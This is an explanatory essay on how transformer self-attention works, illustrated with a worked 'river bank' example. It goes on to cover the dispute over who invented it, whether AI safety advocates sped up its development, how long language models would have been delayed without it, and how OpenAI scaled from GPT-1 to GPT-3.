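A transformer first turns each token into a list of numbers, called a vector. The smaller of the two main models in the paper used 512 numbers per token. The model multiplies this vector by three different matrices, whose entries it learns in training, and so obtains three shorter vectors: a query, a key and a value. The names come from databases, where a search compares a query with the keys of the stored records and returns the value that goes with the matching key. Self-attention returns a blend of all the values, weighted by how well each key matches the query:

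Attention(*Q*, *K*, *V*) = softmax(*QK*ᵀ / √*d*ₖ) *V*

The matrices *Q*, *K* and *V* hold the queries, keys and values of all the tokens, one per row, and *d*ₖ is the number of entries in each key. Softmax turns a row of scores into positive weights that add up to 1. It raises *e* (about 2.718) to the power of each score and divides each result by the sum of all the results.

This example uses the three words "river bank flooded", with invented numbers and keys of length 4, so √*d*ₖ is 2. To update "bank", the model compares its query, (2, 0, 1, 1), with every key by taking their dot product, which is the sum of the products of their matching entries. The key for "river" is (1, 0, 1, 1), so the dot product is 2×1 + 0×0 + 1×1 + 1×1 = 4.

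| Word | Key | Value | Dot product with query | Divided by 2 | *e* to that power | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| river | (1, 0, 1, 1) | (4, 0) | 4 | 2 | 7.39 | 0.665 |
| bank | (0, 1, 1, 1) | (1, 3) | 2 | 1 | 2.72 | 0.245 |
| flooded | (0, 2, 0, 0) | (2, 0) | 0 | 0 | 1.00 | 0.090 |

The new vector for "bank" is 0.665 × (4, 0) + 0.245 × (1, 3) + 0.090 × (2, 0), or about (3.1, 0.7). If the first number stands for water and the second for money, the word's own value, (1, 3), was mostly money, but the new vector is mostly water, which is right for a river bank. In a trained model, single numbers rarely have such clear meanings. The model adds the new vector to the one that "bank" already had, so the original information survives. It does the same calculation for "river" and "flooded" at the same time, because *QK*ᵀ contains the dot products for every pair of words.

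The division by √*d*ₖ matters in training. Without it, the weights in the example would be 0.87, 0.12 and 0.02, much closer to all or nothing. The effect grows with the length of the keys. If the entries of a query and a key are independent random numbers with mean 0 and variance 1, their dot product has variance *d*ₖ. The paper's keys had 64 entries, so the standard deviation would be 8. Softmax would then put nearly all the weight on one word, and small changes to the parameters would hardly alter the output, leaving too little information about which way to adjust them. Dividing by 8 brings the standard deviation back to 1.

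A single set of weights forces the model to mix different kinds of relation, such as grammar and reference, into one average. The transformer therefore runs several attention calculations, called heads, side by side, each with its own three matrices. The smaller model had eight heads, each producing 64 numbers, and joined their outputs to get back to 512. In Vaswani and colleagues' tests, the model translated clearly worse with one head than with eight, and slightly worse with 32. Two heads in one trained model seemed to link the word "its" to the noun it stood for.

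After attention, a small two-layer network processes each position separately. The full translation system stacks six such layers to read the source sentence and six more to write the translation. In the writing half, the model sets the scores for all later words to minus infinity before the softmax, which gives them a weight of zero. Otherwise it could copy the next word of the correct translation during training.

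Nothing in the formula depends on word order, so each word would get the same vector in "dog bites man" as in "man bites dog". "Attention Is All You Need" fixed this by adding a pattern of sines and cosines to each word's vector. The first two numbers of the pattern are 0 and 1 at position 0, 0.84 and 0.54 at position 1, and 0.91 and −0.42 at position 2. Each later pair changes more slowly from one position to the next, so together the pairs identify positions in long texts. Position patterns learned in training worked almost exactly as well.

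### Why it trained faster

A recurrent network computes its summary at each word from its summary at the previous word, so a 50-word sentence takes 50 steps in order, and extra processors cannot reduce that number. A self-attention layer scores each pair of words separately, so a chip can compute all the scores at once. A model still has to run its layers one after another, but the number of layers doesn't grow with the length of the sentence.

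Self-attention also needs less arithmetic than a recurrent layer when sentences are short. The work in one layer grows roughly as *n*² × *d* for self-attention and *n* × *d*² for a recurrent layer, where *n* is the number of tokens and *d* the length of the vectors. With 50 tokens and vectors of 512 numbers, these formulas give about 1.3 million for self-attention and 13 million for a recurrent layer. The two are equal at 512 tokens, and self-attention needs more arithmetic beyond that. Self-attention can also pass information between any two words in a single step. In a recurrent network, the information must pass through every step in between, which makes links between distant words hard to learn.

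All this speeds up training, where the whole correct translation is available in advance. A transformer that writes new text still produces one token at a time, and "Attention Is All You Need" lists making generation less sequential among its research goals.

Vaswani and colleagues tested the design on two standard collections of sentence pairs, 4.5 million for English to German and 36 million for English to French. The usual score, BLEU, measures how much a machine's translation overlaps with a human one, and higher is better. The table gives the results they reported for their own and earlier systems. An ensemble combines several trained models.

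| System | BLEU, German | BLEU, French | Training computation, German (10¹⁸ operations) | Training computation, French (10¹⁸ operations) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GNMT, Google's recurrent system | 24.6 | 39.92 | 23 | 140 |
| ConvS2S, a convolutional network | 25.16 | 40.46 | 9.6 | 150 |
| Mixture of experts, partly Shazeer's earlier work | 26.03 | 40.56 | 20 | 120 |
| ConvS2S, ensemble | 26.36 | 41.29 | 77 | 1,200 |
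| Transformer, base | 27.3 | 38.1 | 3.3 | 3.3 |
| Transformer, big | 28.4 | 41.8 | 23 | 23 |

In English-to-German translation, the base model beat every earlier system, including ensembles, with about a third of the computation used by the least computationally demanding rival. The big model scored another BLEU point higher, but it used as much computation as GNMT and more than twice as much as a single ConvS2S model. The reduction in computation was larger for English-to-French, where the big model beat the best earlier single system with about a fifth of the computation. The base model scored poorly in French, at 38.1 BLEU. The big model's French score is slightly uncertain because the abstract and the table give 41.8, while the main text gives 41.0.

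"Attention Is All You Need" gives rough computation figures, calculated by multiplying training time by the number of chips and an estimate of each chip's speed. Training used one machine with eight Nvidia P100 chips and took 12 hours for the base model and three and a half days for the big one. A university group could have afforded either run, though probably not the many trials that came before. The obstacle to an earlier transformer was therefore mostly a lack of ideas and engineering skill, at least once such chips were on sale.

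### Older ideas and the dispute over credit

Dzmitry Bahdanau, Kyunghyun Cho and Yoshua Bengio added attention to a recurrent translation system in 2014, three years before the transformer. Earlier systems of this type compressed the whole source sentence into one vector before writing the translation. With attention, the system could use learned weights to draw on every source word for each word it wrote. Bahdanau's version had the transformer's central operation, a weighted average over positions, but it connected the translation to the source sentence and still needed recurrent networks to read one and write the other. It also computed its scores with a small extra network, which in practice is slower than the dot product used in the transformer.

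Bahdanau later called attention "a nearly obvious idea", according to *Pandemonium*, a blog history of the transformer. In his view, it only needed graphics chips fast enough to make people take deep learning seriously. Even if he is right about attention, the transformer may have been less obvious, since many people used attention between 2014 and 2017 without removing the recurrent part.

Some groups came close to the transformer's design. Jianpeng Cheng, Li Dong and Mirella Lapata applied attention within a single text in 2016, for machine reading, and other groups did so in 2017 to summarise documents and to represent sentences. These papers added self-attention to a recurrent network. Vaswani and colleagues cite one exception, a 2016 paper by Ankur Parikh, Oscar Täckström, Dipanjan Das and Uszkoreit that used attention without recurrence to judge whether one sentence follows from another.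 This was the small version whose success had not satisfied Uszkoreit. It could not write text, and its basic version ignored word order. Uszkoreit also started the transformer project, so this closest precursor is poor evidence that an independent group was about to arrive at the same design.

Other researchers tried to speed up recurrent networks' work by using convolutions instead, which combine each word with its near neighbours and process all positions at once. ByteNet, from DeepMind, and ConvS2S, from Facebook, could therefore train in parallel, as the transformer does, but information needed several layers to travel between distant words. Kaiser had also worked on a convolutional design. By the spring of 2017 several groups wanted to get rid of recurrence, and the eight researchers at Google differed from the others by relying on self-attention.

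The German computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber dates the invention much earlier. He described fast-weight networks in a technical report in March 1991 and then in a journal article, *Learning to Control Fast-Weight Memories* (Schmidhuber, 1992). In these systems, a slow network learns in the ordinary way. As it processes a sequence, it rewrites the connection strengths of a second network, which serve as a short-term memory.

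The link to attention is algebraic, as the river bank example shows. Without the softmax and the division by 2, attention multiplies each value by its dot product and adds the results, which for "bank" gives 4 × (4, 0) + 2 × (1, 3) + 0 × (2, 0) = (18, 6). The model can get the same answer from a matrix that it builds word by word. For each word, it multiplies every entry of the value by every entry of the key and adds the products to the matrix. After "river", "bank" and "flooded", the matrix has the rows (4, 5, 5, 5) and (0, 3, 3, 3). Multiplying it by the query (2, 0, 1, 1) gives (18, 6) again. This matrix is the fast network, and the slow network updates it by producing the keys and values.

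Schlag, Irie and Schmidhuber (2021), in *Linear Transformers Are Secretly Fast Weight Programmers*, proved this equivalence in general for "linearised" self-attention, the kind without the full softmax. In the example, the matrix has eight entries however long the text is. With more than four words, keys of four numbers can't all be distinct enough to keep the words from interfering with one another. Schlag and colleagues derived a limit of this kind. The 2017 transformer avoids the limit by keeping every key and value separately, but its work grows as the square of the text's length. The fast-weight network also updates its matrix one word at a time, so *Fast Weight Programming and Linear Transformers* (2026) classes such networks as recurrent.

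Schmidhuber restated his claim in June 2026, in an essay about his work in Munich in 1991. The preface is by David Ha of Sakana AI, which Llion Jones co-founded. In *Five Months in Munich*, the newsletter writer akmaier agrees that the core computation of linear transformers existed in 1991 and that later authors should have cited it more. But he credits the 2017 group with combining scaled dot products, several heads, position signals, normalisation and a training recipe in a form that suited the hardware and worked on real text. He used AI to help write the piece and relied on Schmidhuber's own dates, but the 2017 paper supports this point well.

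The 1991 work shows that an idea alone can have little effect on how soon AI advances. Schmidhuber points out that computation cost millions of times more then, and 26 years passed before anyone built a transformer that people wanted to use. His claim also doesn't implicate AI safety advocates, because he published the work nine years before Yudkowsky co-founded the Singularity Institute.

The transformer's inventors arrived at its design through a huge amount of trial and error, according to the writer Gwern. His *You Could’ve Invented Transformers* sketches a course that would lead students to the design from simple word counts by a series of logical steps, which can make the design seem inevitable in hindsight. But he finds one step, from filters that adapt to their input to queries, keys and values, hard to motivate even now. Some of the steps, such as a network called MLP-Mixer, appeared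 only after 2017, so nobody could have followed this path at the time.

### No sign of a safety motive

None of the eight seems to have given the dangers of AI as a reason for the project. NVIDIA, which hosted seven of them on a panel in 2024, reports that they first set out to overcome the limits of recurrent networks. A Financial Times feature, *Transformers the Google scientists who pioneered an AI revolution*, says the work was originally meant for Google Search and Google Translate. Polosukhin needed fast answers. Shazeer thought the group looked fun and smart, and he already believed that language models could one day hold a fluent conversation. Vaswani had a hunch that one design would eventually handle speech, sound and images as well as text.

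The funding shows no link to AI safety advocates either. Seven of the authors were Google employees and Gomez was an intern. In their acknowledgements, they thank two researchers for comments and name no outside funder. Google soon filed provisional patents on the work, mainly for defensive purposes, and let the group publish the design and the code. The company generally believed that it would profit from any advance in the technology.

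The transformer has some connections to people associated with AI safety, but they don't show that concern about safety caused anyone to work on self-attention. AI research was a small world in the mid-2010s. Nal Kalchbrenner, one of the two researchers in the acknowledgements, had led the work on ByteNet at DeepMind, whose co-founder Shane Legg worried about AGI. Ilya Sutskever, who later helped to start OpenAI, had worked with Kaiser on an earlier parallel design. He had also co-written an important paper on neural translation at Google in 2014, before he went to the meeting in Puerto Rico. Gomez studied in the laboratory of Geoffrey Hinton, who did not become one of the best-known voices on the dangers of AI until 2023.

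"Attention Is All You Need" contains one remark that a safety researcher might welcome. It suggests that self-attention could have the side benefit of making models easier to interpret, because people can inspect which words the model weighted most. The paper illustrates this with grammar.

The authors' silence about safety as a motive is weaker evidence than a denial, but if any of them had started the project for the sake of safety, it would probably have become known. Most of their recollections date from after ChatGPT, when an early worry about powerful AI would have made a good story and they would have risked nothing by mentioning it.

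### Christiano's argument and its limits

Paul Christiano, who helped develop RLHF at OpenAI, cited the transformer's origin in his own defence. In a comment on Christiano (2023), *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research*, a reader wrote that GPT and RLHF had both started as alignment strategies but had turned out very useful for building more powerful AI. When pressed for details, the reader said he had heard that a system that imitates people would be safer than one that learns by reinforcement across many tasks, and that the inventor of the architecture had worked on text generation for this reason. Christiano replied that normal researchers working on language at Google had introduced the transformer. He added that pre-training it to generate text was a natural next step, which Alec Radford took at OpenAI for reasons unrelated to alignment. The reader checked and agreed that he had been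 wrong, saying he had been misled because much of OpenAI's research at the time had the vague aim of building AGI and making it good.

Christiano had a stake in the dispute, since readers were accusing him of speeding up AI. But the paper and its authors' recollections support his claim about Google. The transformer may even have influenced safety research, rather than the other way around. In mid-2017, before the transformer was available, Christiano and Radford built a prototype of human feedback training on LSTM language models, but it didn't look promising enough to scale up. Safety researchers at OpenAI later did this work on transformers, which Google had invented.

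His reply refutes the claim that safety researchers invented the main technology behind ChatGPT, but it doesn't answer a more careful version of the charge. If ChatGPT could not have arrived by 2022 without both the transformer and a bet of a great deal of money on a very large one, then whoever made that bet brought ChatGPT forward. Google's supplying the design for free doesn't reduce their effect. Christiano seems to accept this. In the same discussion, he said the strongest argument against people like him was that safety-motivated researchers had helped to train language models at all, which he thought mattered more than RLHF.

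Some critics of the safety community go further and claim that only people who took AGI seriously would have made the bet. In their view, such people speed up the field by working out what to build next, while most researchers work on whatever is already respectable. Google offers some support for this, since its senior managers saw the transformer as one more interesting project, and several of the paper's authors recall that their bosses seldom asked about it. The paper's largest translation model had 213 million parameters, and nobody at Google rushed to build one a thousand times larger.

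Around the time the transformer paper came out, Shazeer, one of the inventors, proposed to Google's executives that the company abandon its entire search index and train a huge transformer to do the job. Even Kaiser, his co-author, thought the idea ridiculous, and Shazeer didn't have the authority to spend the money himself. But he had reached the idea without help from AI safety advocates, so they were not the only people who could see a reason to build very large language models.

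## How much later language models would have come without the transformer

Safety advocates did not invent the transformer, so they are not responsible for any years it saved. The number of years still matters to the dispute, because the transformer was probably the largest single invention behind ChatGPT. If language models would have come only a year later without it, a smaller technique is unlikely to have sped them up by several years.

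The length of the delay depends on the alternative history. In a mild version, the eight researchers at Google never publish their design and another group finds it later. Estimating that delay means guessing what other researchers would have done. In a harsher version, nobody finds it, and engineers have to build language models out of recurrent networks, convolutions or something else. Some measurements exist for this version, because anyone can still train an LSTM and compare it with a transformer.

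### If another group had found it

Rivals had most of the transformer's parts by the spring of 2017. Facebook's ConvS2S trained in parallel, used attention to connect the translation to the source sentence, and added position signals to the words. It still relied on convolutions to connect words within a text. DeepMind's ByteNet spaced out its convolutions so that each layer could draw on roughly twice as much text as the one before. Connecting two words 64 places apart still took about six layers. As Gwern points out in *You Could’ve Invented Transformers*, a signal that has to pass through many layers is easily lost, even one as simple as what a pronoun refers to. Many other groups had LSTMs with attention.

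So a rival needed to apply attention within a single text and remove nearly everything else from the model. The field took three years to do this, though it looks like a small step now. Gwern suggests teaching the idea by starting with a cruder version, in which each word can draw on only one other word, and then asking students why it shouldn't draw on the rest too. Someone at Facebook or a university could have reached the idea by that route in 2018.

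The history of science offers some support for this. In 1922 the sociologists William Ogburn and Dorothy Thomas listed 148 inventions and discoveries that two or more people had made independently, including calculus and natural selection. They concluded that inventions become almost inevitable once the necessary knowledge is in place. Robert Merton argued in the 1960s that such multiple discoveries are the norm in science. He thought many discoveries credited to one person would have been made by several if the others hadn't stopped work when they saw the first publication.

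Merton's point applies well to the transformer. Google published the paper in June 2017 and released the code soon after, so anyone six months behind had good reason to drop their own project and use Google's. The lack of a second, independent transformer is therefore weak evidence that nobody else was close.

But a list of multiple discoveries can't show how common they are. Ogburn and Thomas collected discoveries that had been made twice, and nobody can list the inventions that would have come thirty years later without their first inventor. Such lists also depend on how similar two inventions must be to count as the same one. Schmidhuber's fast-weight networks of 1991 might count as an early transformer on a loose definition, and would then show that a gap of 26 years is possible. A case can also make the list even if the second discovery came long after the first, so even if someone else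 would have invented the transformer, it might have come a decade later.

A rival that invented the transformer would also have had to recognize its value. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues at MIT, whose experiments provide the best measurements of the transformer's advantage, warn in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) that an invention whose benefit grows with computation may look modest in a small trial. The group at Google nearly missed the advantage, because its early versions only matched an LSTM until Shazeer rewrote the code. A less skilled team might have tried self-attention in 2018, found that it did no better than an LSTM, and moved on.

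A reasonable guess for the delay is one to two years. A much longer delay seems unlikely because many groups were trying to get rid of recurrence. Someone might also have found the design within months, especially since the eight researchers' colleagues at Google already knew about the idea.

### The argument over what recurrent networks would have done

In a 2021 forum debate on whether AI advances in jumps, one participant called the transformer a clear example of a jump. He noted that hardly anyone had built an LSTM language model with more than 100 million parameters, and thought this was because such models stopped improving with size at around that point. He argued that without the transformer, OpenAI would have spent perhaps $10 million on a giant recurrent network, seen a disappointing result and given up, and that Google, Facebook and several organisations in China and South Korea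 would not have built their large models either. He thought this counterfactual was observable, because no recurrent network that scaled as well had appeared since.

His opponent answered that nobody can observe it, because it depends on what other researchers would have tried and how well it would have worked. He also asked which counterfactual was meant. LSTMs with attention were already popular when the transformer appeared, so he wanted to know whether, in the imagined world, attention never caught on, or everybody used it but nobody thought of applying it within a text, or something else. He said he might agree about the consequences, depending on the answer, but he would be less interested in a counterfactual he considered implausible.

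The opponent is right about the evidence. Researchers had little reason to look for a better recurrent network after 2017 because they had the transformer, so their failure to find one is weak evidence that they would have failed had they needed one. Some were also studying how recurrent networks improve with scale. In December 2017, Joel Hestness and colleagues at Baidu showed, in a paper that does not cite the transformer, that the error of LSTM language models falls predictably as the training data grows. But the first participant has the stronger argument about money. A company decides whether to pay for a model ten times larger by looking at how much the last enlargement improved results, and enlarging an LSTM improved them less than enlarging a transformer did.

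### How large the advantage was

The size of the transformer's advantage in the original translation results depends on the comparison. In French, the big transformer roughly matched Facebook's ensemble of convolutional models with about a fiftieth of the computation. In German, it translated better than Google's older recurrent system but saved no computation.

Jared Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI compared LSTMs and transformers as language models in their 2020 scaling laws paper. LSTMs predicted the first words of a passage about as well as transformers did, but they stopped improving after fewer than 100 tokens of context, while transformers kept improving as the passage went on. The gap widened as the models grew.

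Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic progress in language models*, estimated the transformer's contribution statistically, using published results for 231 language models from 2012 to 2023 on two standard sources of test text, Wikipedia and the Penn Treebank. They fitted a formula that predicts a model's error from its size and the amount of its training data, and that treats each year of better algorithms as though it multiplied both. On their central estimate, the computation needed to reach a given error halved about every eight months. They estimated that developers using the older designs would have needed 7.2 times as much computation to match the transformer's results, with a 95 percent interval from 3.3 to 45.7. They equate this compute-equivalent gain to nearly two years of the field's algorithmic progress.

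They could not tell from their data whether the gain was the same for small and large models. They compared around 90 versions of the formula and chose one that assumes all designs benefit equally from scale, but versions without that assumption predicted held-out results almost as well. The published models also differed in many ways besides architecture, so the fit has to separate the transformer's effect from everything else that changed at the time.

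Gundlach and colleagues avoided this problem by training the models themselves. They built a modern transformer, a second transformer with components typical of 2017, and an LSTM, and trained each at a range of sizes on the same collection of web pages. The transformers had 1.6 million to 29 million parameters and the LSTMs 1.6 million to 20.5 million. Neglecting the older LSTM design could easily have biased the comparison, but they took some trouble over it. They tuned its learning rate (the size of each adjustment in training) separately and tested a two-layer version, which did worse than one layer. They also left out dropout, a standard technique that switches off random parts of a network during training, because the LSTM improved a good deal without it.

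For each design they fitted a curve to the best results at each level of computation:

*L* − 1.9 = *A* × *C*^(−*α*)

Here *L* is the model's error and *C* is the number of arithmetic operations in training. The 1.9 is the part of the error that no model can remove, because text is partly unpredictable. The exponent *α*, which determines how quickly the rest shrinks as *C* grows, was 0.093 for the modern transformer and 0.067 for the LSTM. With ten times the computation, the transformer's removable error falls by about 19 percent and the LSTM's by about 14 percent.

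Because of this small difference, the gap in computation widens as the error falls. To reach an error of 5.3, equivalent to giving the right token a probability of 1 in 200, the LSTM needed 7.9 times as much computation as the transformer. For an error of 4.4, or about 1 in 81, it needed 29 times as much. Setting the two curves equal shows that this ratio grows in proportion to *C*^(1 − 0.067/0.093), or *C*^0.28, where *C* is the LSTM's computation, so it nearly doubles with each tenfold increase in *C*. Gundlach and colleagues estimate a ratio of about 77 at 2017 levels of computation and, by extending the curves, attribute a ratio of 352 to the switch from LSTMs to early transformers at 2023 levels. They cite another 2025 study, by Sanderson and colleagues, which estimates a ratio of 20 to 50 for models trained with about 10¹⁹ operations. They also credit Ho and colleagues with an estimate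 of 60, which is hard to reconcile with the interval that Ho and colleagues gave.

Later refinements to the transformer mattered much less. The 2017-style transformer had an exponent of 0.089, close to the modern one, and most of the changes that Gundlach and colleagues tested saved less than a factor of two. The forum essay *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, which draws on their results, puts all other improvements to the core learning method since 2018 at perhaps a factor of ten. If those refinements are typical, bringing an LSTM up to the transformer's level would have taken many small improvements.

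The figure of 352 is much less reliable than 7.9 because it is extrapolated far beyond the measurements. The largest LSTM run used about 10¹⁷ operations, at the usual six per parameter and token, and the levels of 2023 are about a hundred thousand times higher. Gundlach and colleagues estimate that all algorithmic improvements, including the transformer, had cut the computation needed by a factor of 3,360 by 2023. When they shrank or widened the gap between the two exponents by 25 percent, holding the measured results at 10¹⁶ operations fixed, that factor ranged from 485 to 35,860. They also found very little earlier work on how to scale LSTMs. Engineers spent years learning to scale transformers well, and the same effort might have improved the LSTM's curve.

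Other features of the test may understate the transformer's advantage. The training passages were only 128 tokens long, and Kaplan's results suggest that its advantage is largest on longer ones. The comparison also counts only arithmetic operations, not the chip time an LSTM may waste by processing tokens one at a time.

### What newer recurrent networks can tell us

Recurrent designs have improved a great deal since the transformer appeared. In 2025 a group led by Sepp Hochreiter, a co-inventor of the LSTM, reported that its successor to the LSTM, called xLSTM, reached a lower error than transformers for the same training computation, in models of up to 7 billion parameters. That October the Chinese company Moonshot AI reported that a hybrid with three recurrent-style layers for each layer of full attention did better than a comparable transformer. Both groups were testing their own designs,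 but if their results hold up, a large language model does not strictly need the 2017 architecture.

These models are poor evidence of how soon a substitute would have arrived, because their designers already knew about the transformer. They could borrow its arrangement of layers, its training recipes and its way of processing a whole text in parallel. They also knew from the GPT models that very large language models were worth building, which nobody knew in 2017. Several of the new designs are related to Schmidhuber's fast-weight networks, so some of the mathematics had been available for decades, but researchers returned to it mainly to reduce the computation transformers need for long texts.

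The newer designs make it unlikely that the field would have stayed with the plain LSTM until 2023. Gundlach and colleagues deliberately left out later variants such as xLSTM, so their gap of 352 is calculated at a 2023 level of computation but for an architecture that people would have had six more years to improve.

### Turning the gap into years

If an older design needs *k* times the computation for the same result, and the computation that developers use grows by a factor *g* each year, the older design catches up after *t* years, when *g*ᵗ = *k*. The delay is therefore

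*t* = ln *k* / ln *g*

With *k* = 10 and *g* = 5, this is 2.30 / 1.61, or about 1.4 years.

The formula assumes a fixed gap. If the gap grows with scale, the LSTM needs even more computation to catch up. Suppose it needs *r* times the computation of the transformer it has to match, and the gap starts at *k* and grows as *r*^0.28, as in the experiments by Gundlach and colleagues. Then *r* = *k* × *r*^0.28, so *r* = *k*^(1/0.72), and the delay becomes ln *k* / (0.72 × ln *g*). If computation grows fivefold a year and the gap starts at 10, *r* is about 24.5 and the delay is about 2.0 years. The table applies both formulas to the published gaps at the same growth rate.

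| Source of the gap | *k* | Delay if the gap is fixed | Delay if the gap grows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ho and colleagues | 7.2 | 1.2 years | 1.7 years |
| Invented example | 10 | 1.4 years | 2.0 years |
| Gundlach and colleagues, computation of 2017 | 77 | 2.7 years | 3.7 years |
| Gundlach and colleagues, computation of 2023 | 352 | 3.6 years | 5.1 years |

The first row gives 1.2 years and Ho and colleagues give nearly two, although both start from the same factor of 7.2. They estimated how long the field's algorithms would take to improve by that factor, while the formula gives the time developers would take to buy that much more computation, which was shorter.

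The growth rate is the weakest part of the calculation. Gundlach and colleagues use a historical rate of 4.1 for notable models, which lengthens the longest delay in the table from 5.1 to 5.8 years. But developers increased their computation that fast partly because larger transformers kept getting better, and they would probably have spent less on a design that improved less with size. If computation had only doubled each year, a fixed tenfold gap would have caused a delay of 3.3 years, and the 352-fold gap would have caused one of almost twelve years if it kept growing. This part of the first debater's case survives the objection to his evidence. He expected companies to stop enlarging their models, in which case the formula gives no finite delay.

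A substitute for the transformer would have shortened the delay. Suppose someone had found an equally good design a year after the transformer. If each later step had to come a fixed time after the invention, everything would have arrived a year late. But if later models were limited by computing power, a model from 2020 might have arrived almost on time, since developers would have had the same chips and two years with the new design. An inferior substitute that reduced the gap from a factor of 10 to a factor of 2 would have left a delay of about five months, assuming fivefold growth a year.

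If nobody had found a good alternative to the LSTM, the language models of the early 2020s would therefore have arrived perhaps two to six years later, and later still if investors had lost interest. Someone probably would have found one, since many groups were already trying to replace recurrence. If another group had found the transformer or something close to it by 2019, the first GPT models would have come one to two years late. The delay to ChatGPT would probably have been shorter. It came out more than five years after the transformer, so developers would have had three years to catch up, and chips would have kept getting cheaper whether or not Google published.

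## Who scaled up GPT, and who else would have done it

Once Google had published the transformer, anyone with enough chips and good engineers could build a bigger one. OpenAI went furthest, from 117 million parameters in its first GPT (generative pre-trained transformer) in June 2018 to 175 billion in GPT-3 in May 2020. People worried about the dangers of AI held leading roles in this work, so the case that they sped up AI is strong here unless someone else would soon have done the same.

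### Three models in two years

Alec Radford, a researcher at OpenAI, started the GPT series. He trained a transformer to predict the next word in a large collection of books, then trained it further on labelled examples of each task he wanted it to do. When OpenAI announced the model, GPT-1, it argued that labelled examples are expensive and plain text is abundant, so pre-training could grow along with computing power. Andrew Dai and Quoc Le at Google had already pre-trained recurrent networks on plain text in 2015, and Jeremy Howard and Sebastian Ruder published a similar two-stage method, also with a recurrent network, a few months before GPT-1.

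GPT-2, announced in February 2019, was about thirteen times larger than the first GPT. Radford and his colleagues trained it on web pages that Reddit users had linked to in posts with a score of at least 3, which was a simple way to filter for quality. Their paper, *Language Models are Unsupervised Multitask Learners*, describes existing systems as "narrow experts" and proposes that a model could learn tasks from examples that occur naturally in text. Web pages contain translations, summaries and answered questions, so a model that predicts them well has to learn some skill at each of these tasks.

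*Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown, Mann and colleagues, 2020) tested this idea with GPT-3, which was more than a hundred times the size of GPT-2. A user can give GPT-3 a few English words with their French translations, add another English word, and let the model continue the pattern, without any change to its parameters. When given example questions and answers before each question, GPT-3 answered 71.2 percent of a set of quiz questions correctly. Google's T5 scored 50.1 percent, even after further training for such questions. T5 did better on questions that people had typed into Google's search engine, with 34.5 percent to GPT-3's 29.9.

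The table gives computation in petaflop/s-days, each equal to 10¹⁵ operations a second for one day. Most of the figures come from Brown and colleagues. The amount of text for GPT-2 comes from *Understanding the Capabilities, Limitations, and Societal Impact of Large Language Models* (2021), a report on a workshop about GPT-3, and GPT-1's size and text come from *GPT-1*, an online summary.

| Model | Parameters | Training text | Computation (petaflop/s-days) |
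|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-1, June 2018 | 117 million | about 800 million words of books | about 1 |
| GPT-2, February 2019 | 1.5 billion | 40 gigabytes of web pages | tens |
| GPT-3, May 2020 | 175 billion | 300 billion tokens, mostly web pages | 3,640 |

### What Radford, Sutskever and Amodei wanted

Nothing suggests that Radford started the GPT series for safety reasons. Ilya Sutskever, who co-wrote the GPT-1 paper, believed that neural networks would keep improving as they grew, and the contribution list in the GPT-3 paper credits him as an early advocate of scaling up such models. He attended the Puerto Rico meeting on AI risk in 2015, but he could have held this view without worrying about AI, since he had helped build a famous image-recognition network in 2012 by using more computation than his competitors.

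Dario Amodei, by contrast, came to language models from a safety project, the journalist Karen Hao reports in *Empire of AI* (2025). In 2017 one of his teams had taught a simulated figure to do backflips by asking people which of its attempts looked better. Amodei wanted to use human feedback on something less like a toy, but GPT-1 wasn't good enough. He told Hao in 2019 that people should be able to talk to the model and correct it, and that it had to be capable of a serious discussion of human values. He began working with Radford, and other safety researchers helped train the progressively larger models that led to GPT-2.

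That motive justifies building a model good enough to talk to, which is far smaller than the largest model anyone can build. Hao describes a different argument for GPT-3. Many people at OpenAI had doubted that language was a promising route to AGI until GPT-2 changed their minds, and the company's robotics project was slow and expensive. Amodei began to think that scaling up language models might be the fastest route. OpenAI had just warned that GPT-2 could be misused and was releasing it in stages, and a much larger model would presumably be more dangerous. Amodei concluded that OpenAI should scale up as fast as possible but delay the release, so that it had time to make the model safe before less careful competitors caught up.

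Microsoft was about to deliver a supercomputer with 10,000 of Nvidia's best chips, when training on a few dozen chips counted as large-scale. Amodei wanted to use all of them at once for a single model. Some of his colleagues doubted that it would work, and some argued that growing more gradually would be more scientific and predictable. Sutskever, Greg Brockman and Sam Altman backed Amodei for different reasons. Hao mentions that Brockman wanted to raise the company's profile and that Altman liked to take the most ambitious option. According to the GPT-3 paper, training used only part of the cluster. The paper's contribution list names Amodei as the person who "designed and led the research".

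His argument depended on OpenAI keeping its lead, and OpenAI gave away much of it. The GPT-3 paper of May 2020 describes the model's dimensions, the mixture of text and the training settings, and the next month OpenAI began offering outside developers access to the model. The safety research that was supposed to benefit gained little at first. Paul Christiano said in the discussion under *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research* that he had expected more ambitious methods of supervising AI to start working on "Curie", one of the smaller GPT-3 models, but he had been wrong by about two orders of magnitude.

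### A formula for the return on computation

Amodei's group also worked out what a bigger model would gain. Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, trained transformers with up to 1.5 billion parameters and measured how the prediction error fell. With plenty of text and long training, the error *L* depended on the number of parameters *N* as a power law:

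*L* = (8.8 × 10¹³ / *N*)^0.076

For a model of GPT-2's size, the number in brackets is about 58,700, and raising it to the power 0.076 gives an error of 2.30, equivalent to giving the right token a probability of one in ten. For GPT-3's 175 billion parameters, the number is about 503 and the error is 1.60, or a probability of one in five. OpenAI stopped training GPT-3 well before it had learned all it could, so the paper's separate formula for computation is fairer. It gives an error of about 1.76 for GPT-3's 3,640 petaflop/s-days. Brown and colleagues found that the trend held for another two orders of magnitude of computation, with at most a slight bend.

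A manager deciding whether to pay for a model ten times larger could now estimate the result from small runs. The estimate didn't depend on new inventions. Kaplan and colleagues found that the shape of the network hardly mattered. For example, a model with 6 very wide layers came within 3 percent of one with 48 narrower layers. They saw no sign that the trend was about to level off, although they knew it eventually must.

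The same formulas could have discouraged a manager from spending more. Ten times the computation lowers the error by only 11 percent, and halving the error takes about a million times the computation. The formulas also don't predict what a model can do at the lower error, which determines whether the improvement is worth the money. Kaplan and colleagues acknowledged that smooth improvement in the error might hide sudden changes in ability. So the scaling laws probably persuaded few people to spend large sums until they saw what GPT-3 could do.

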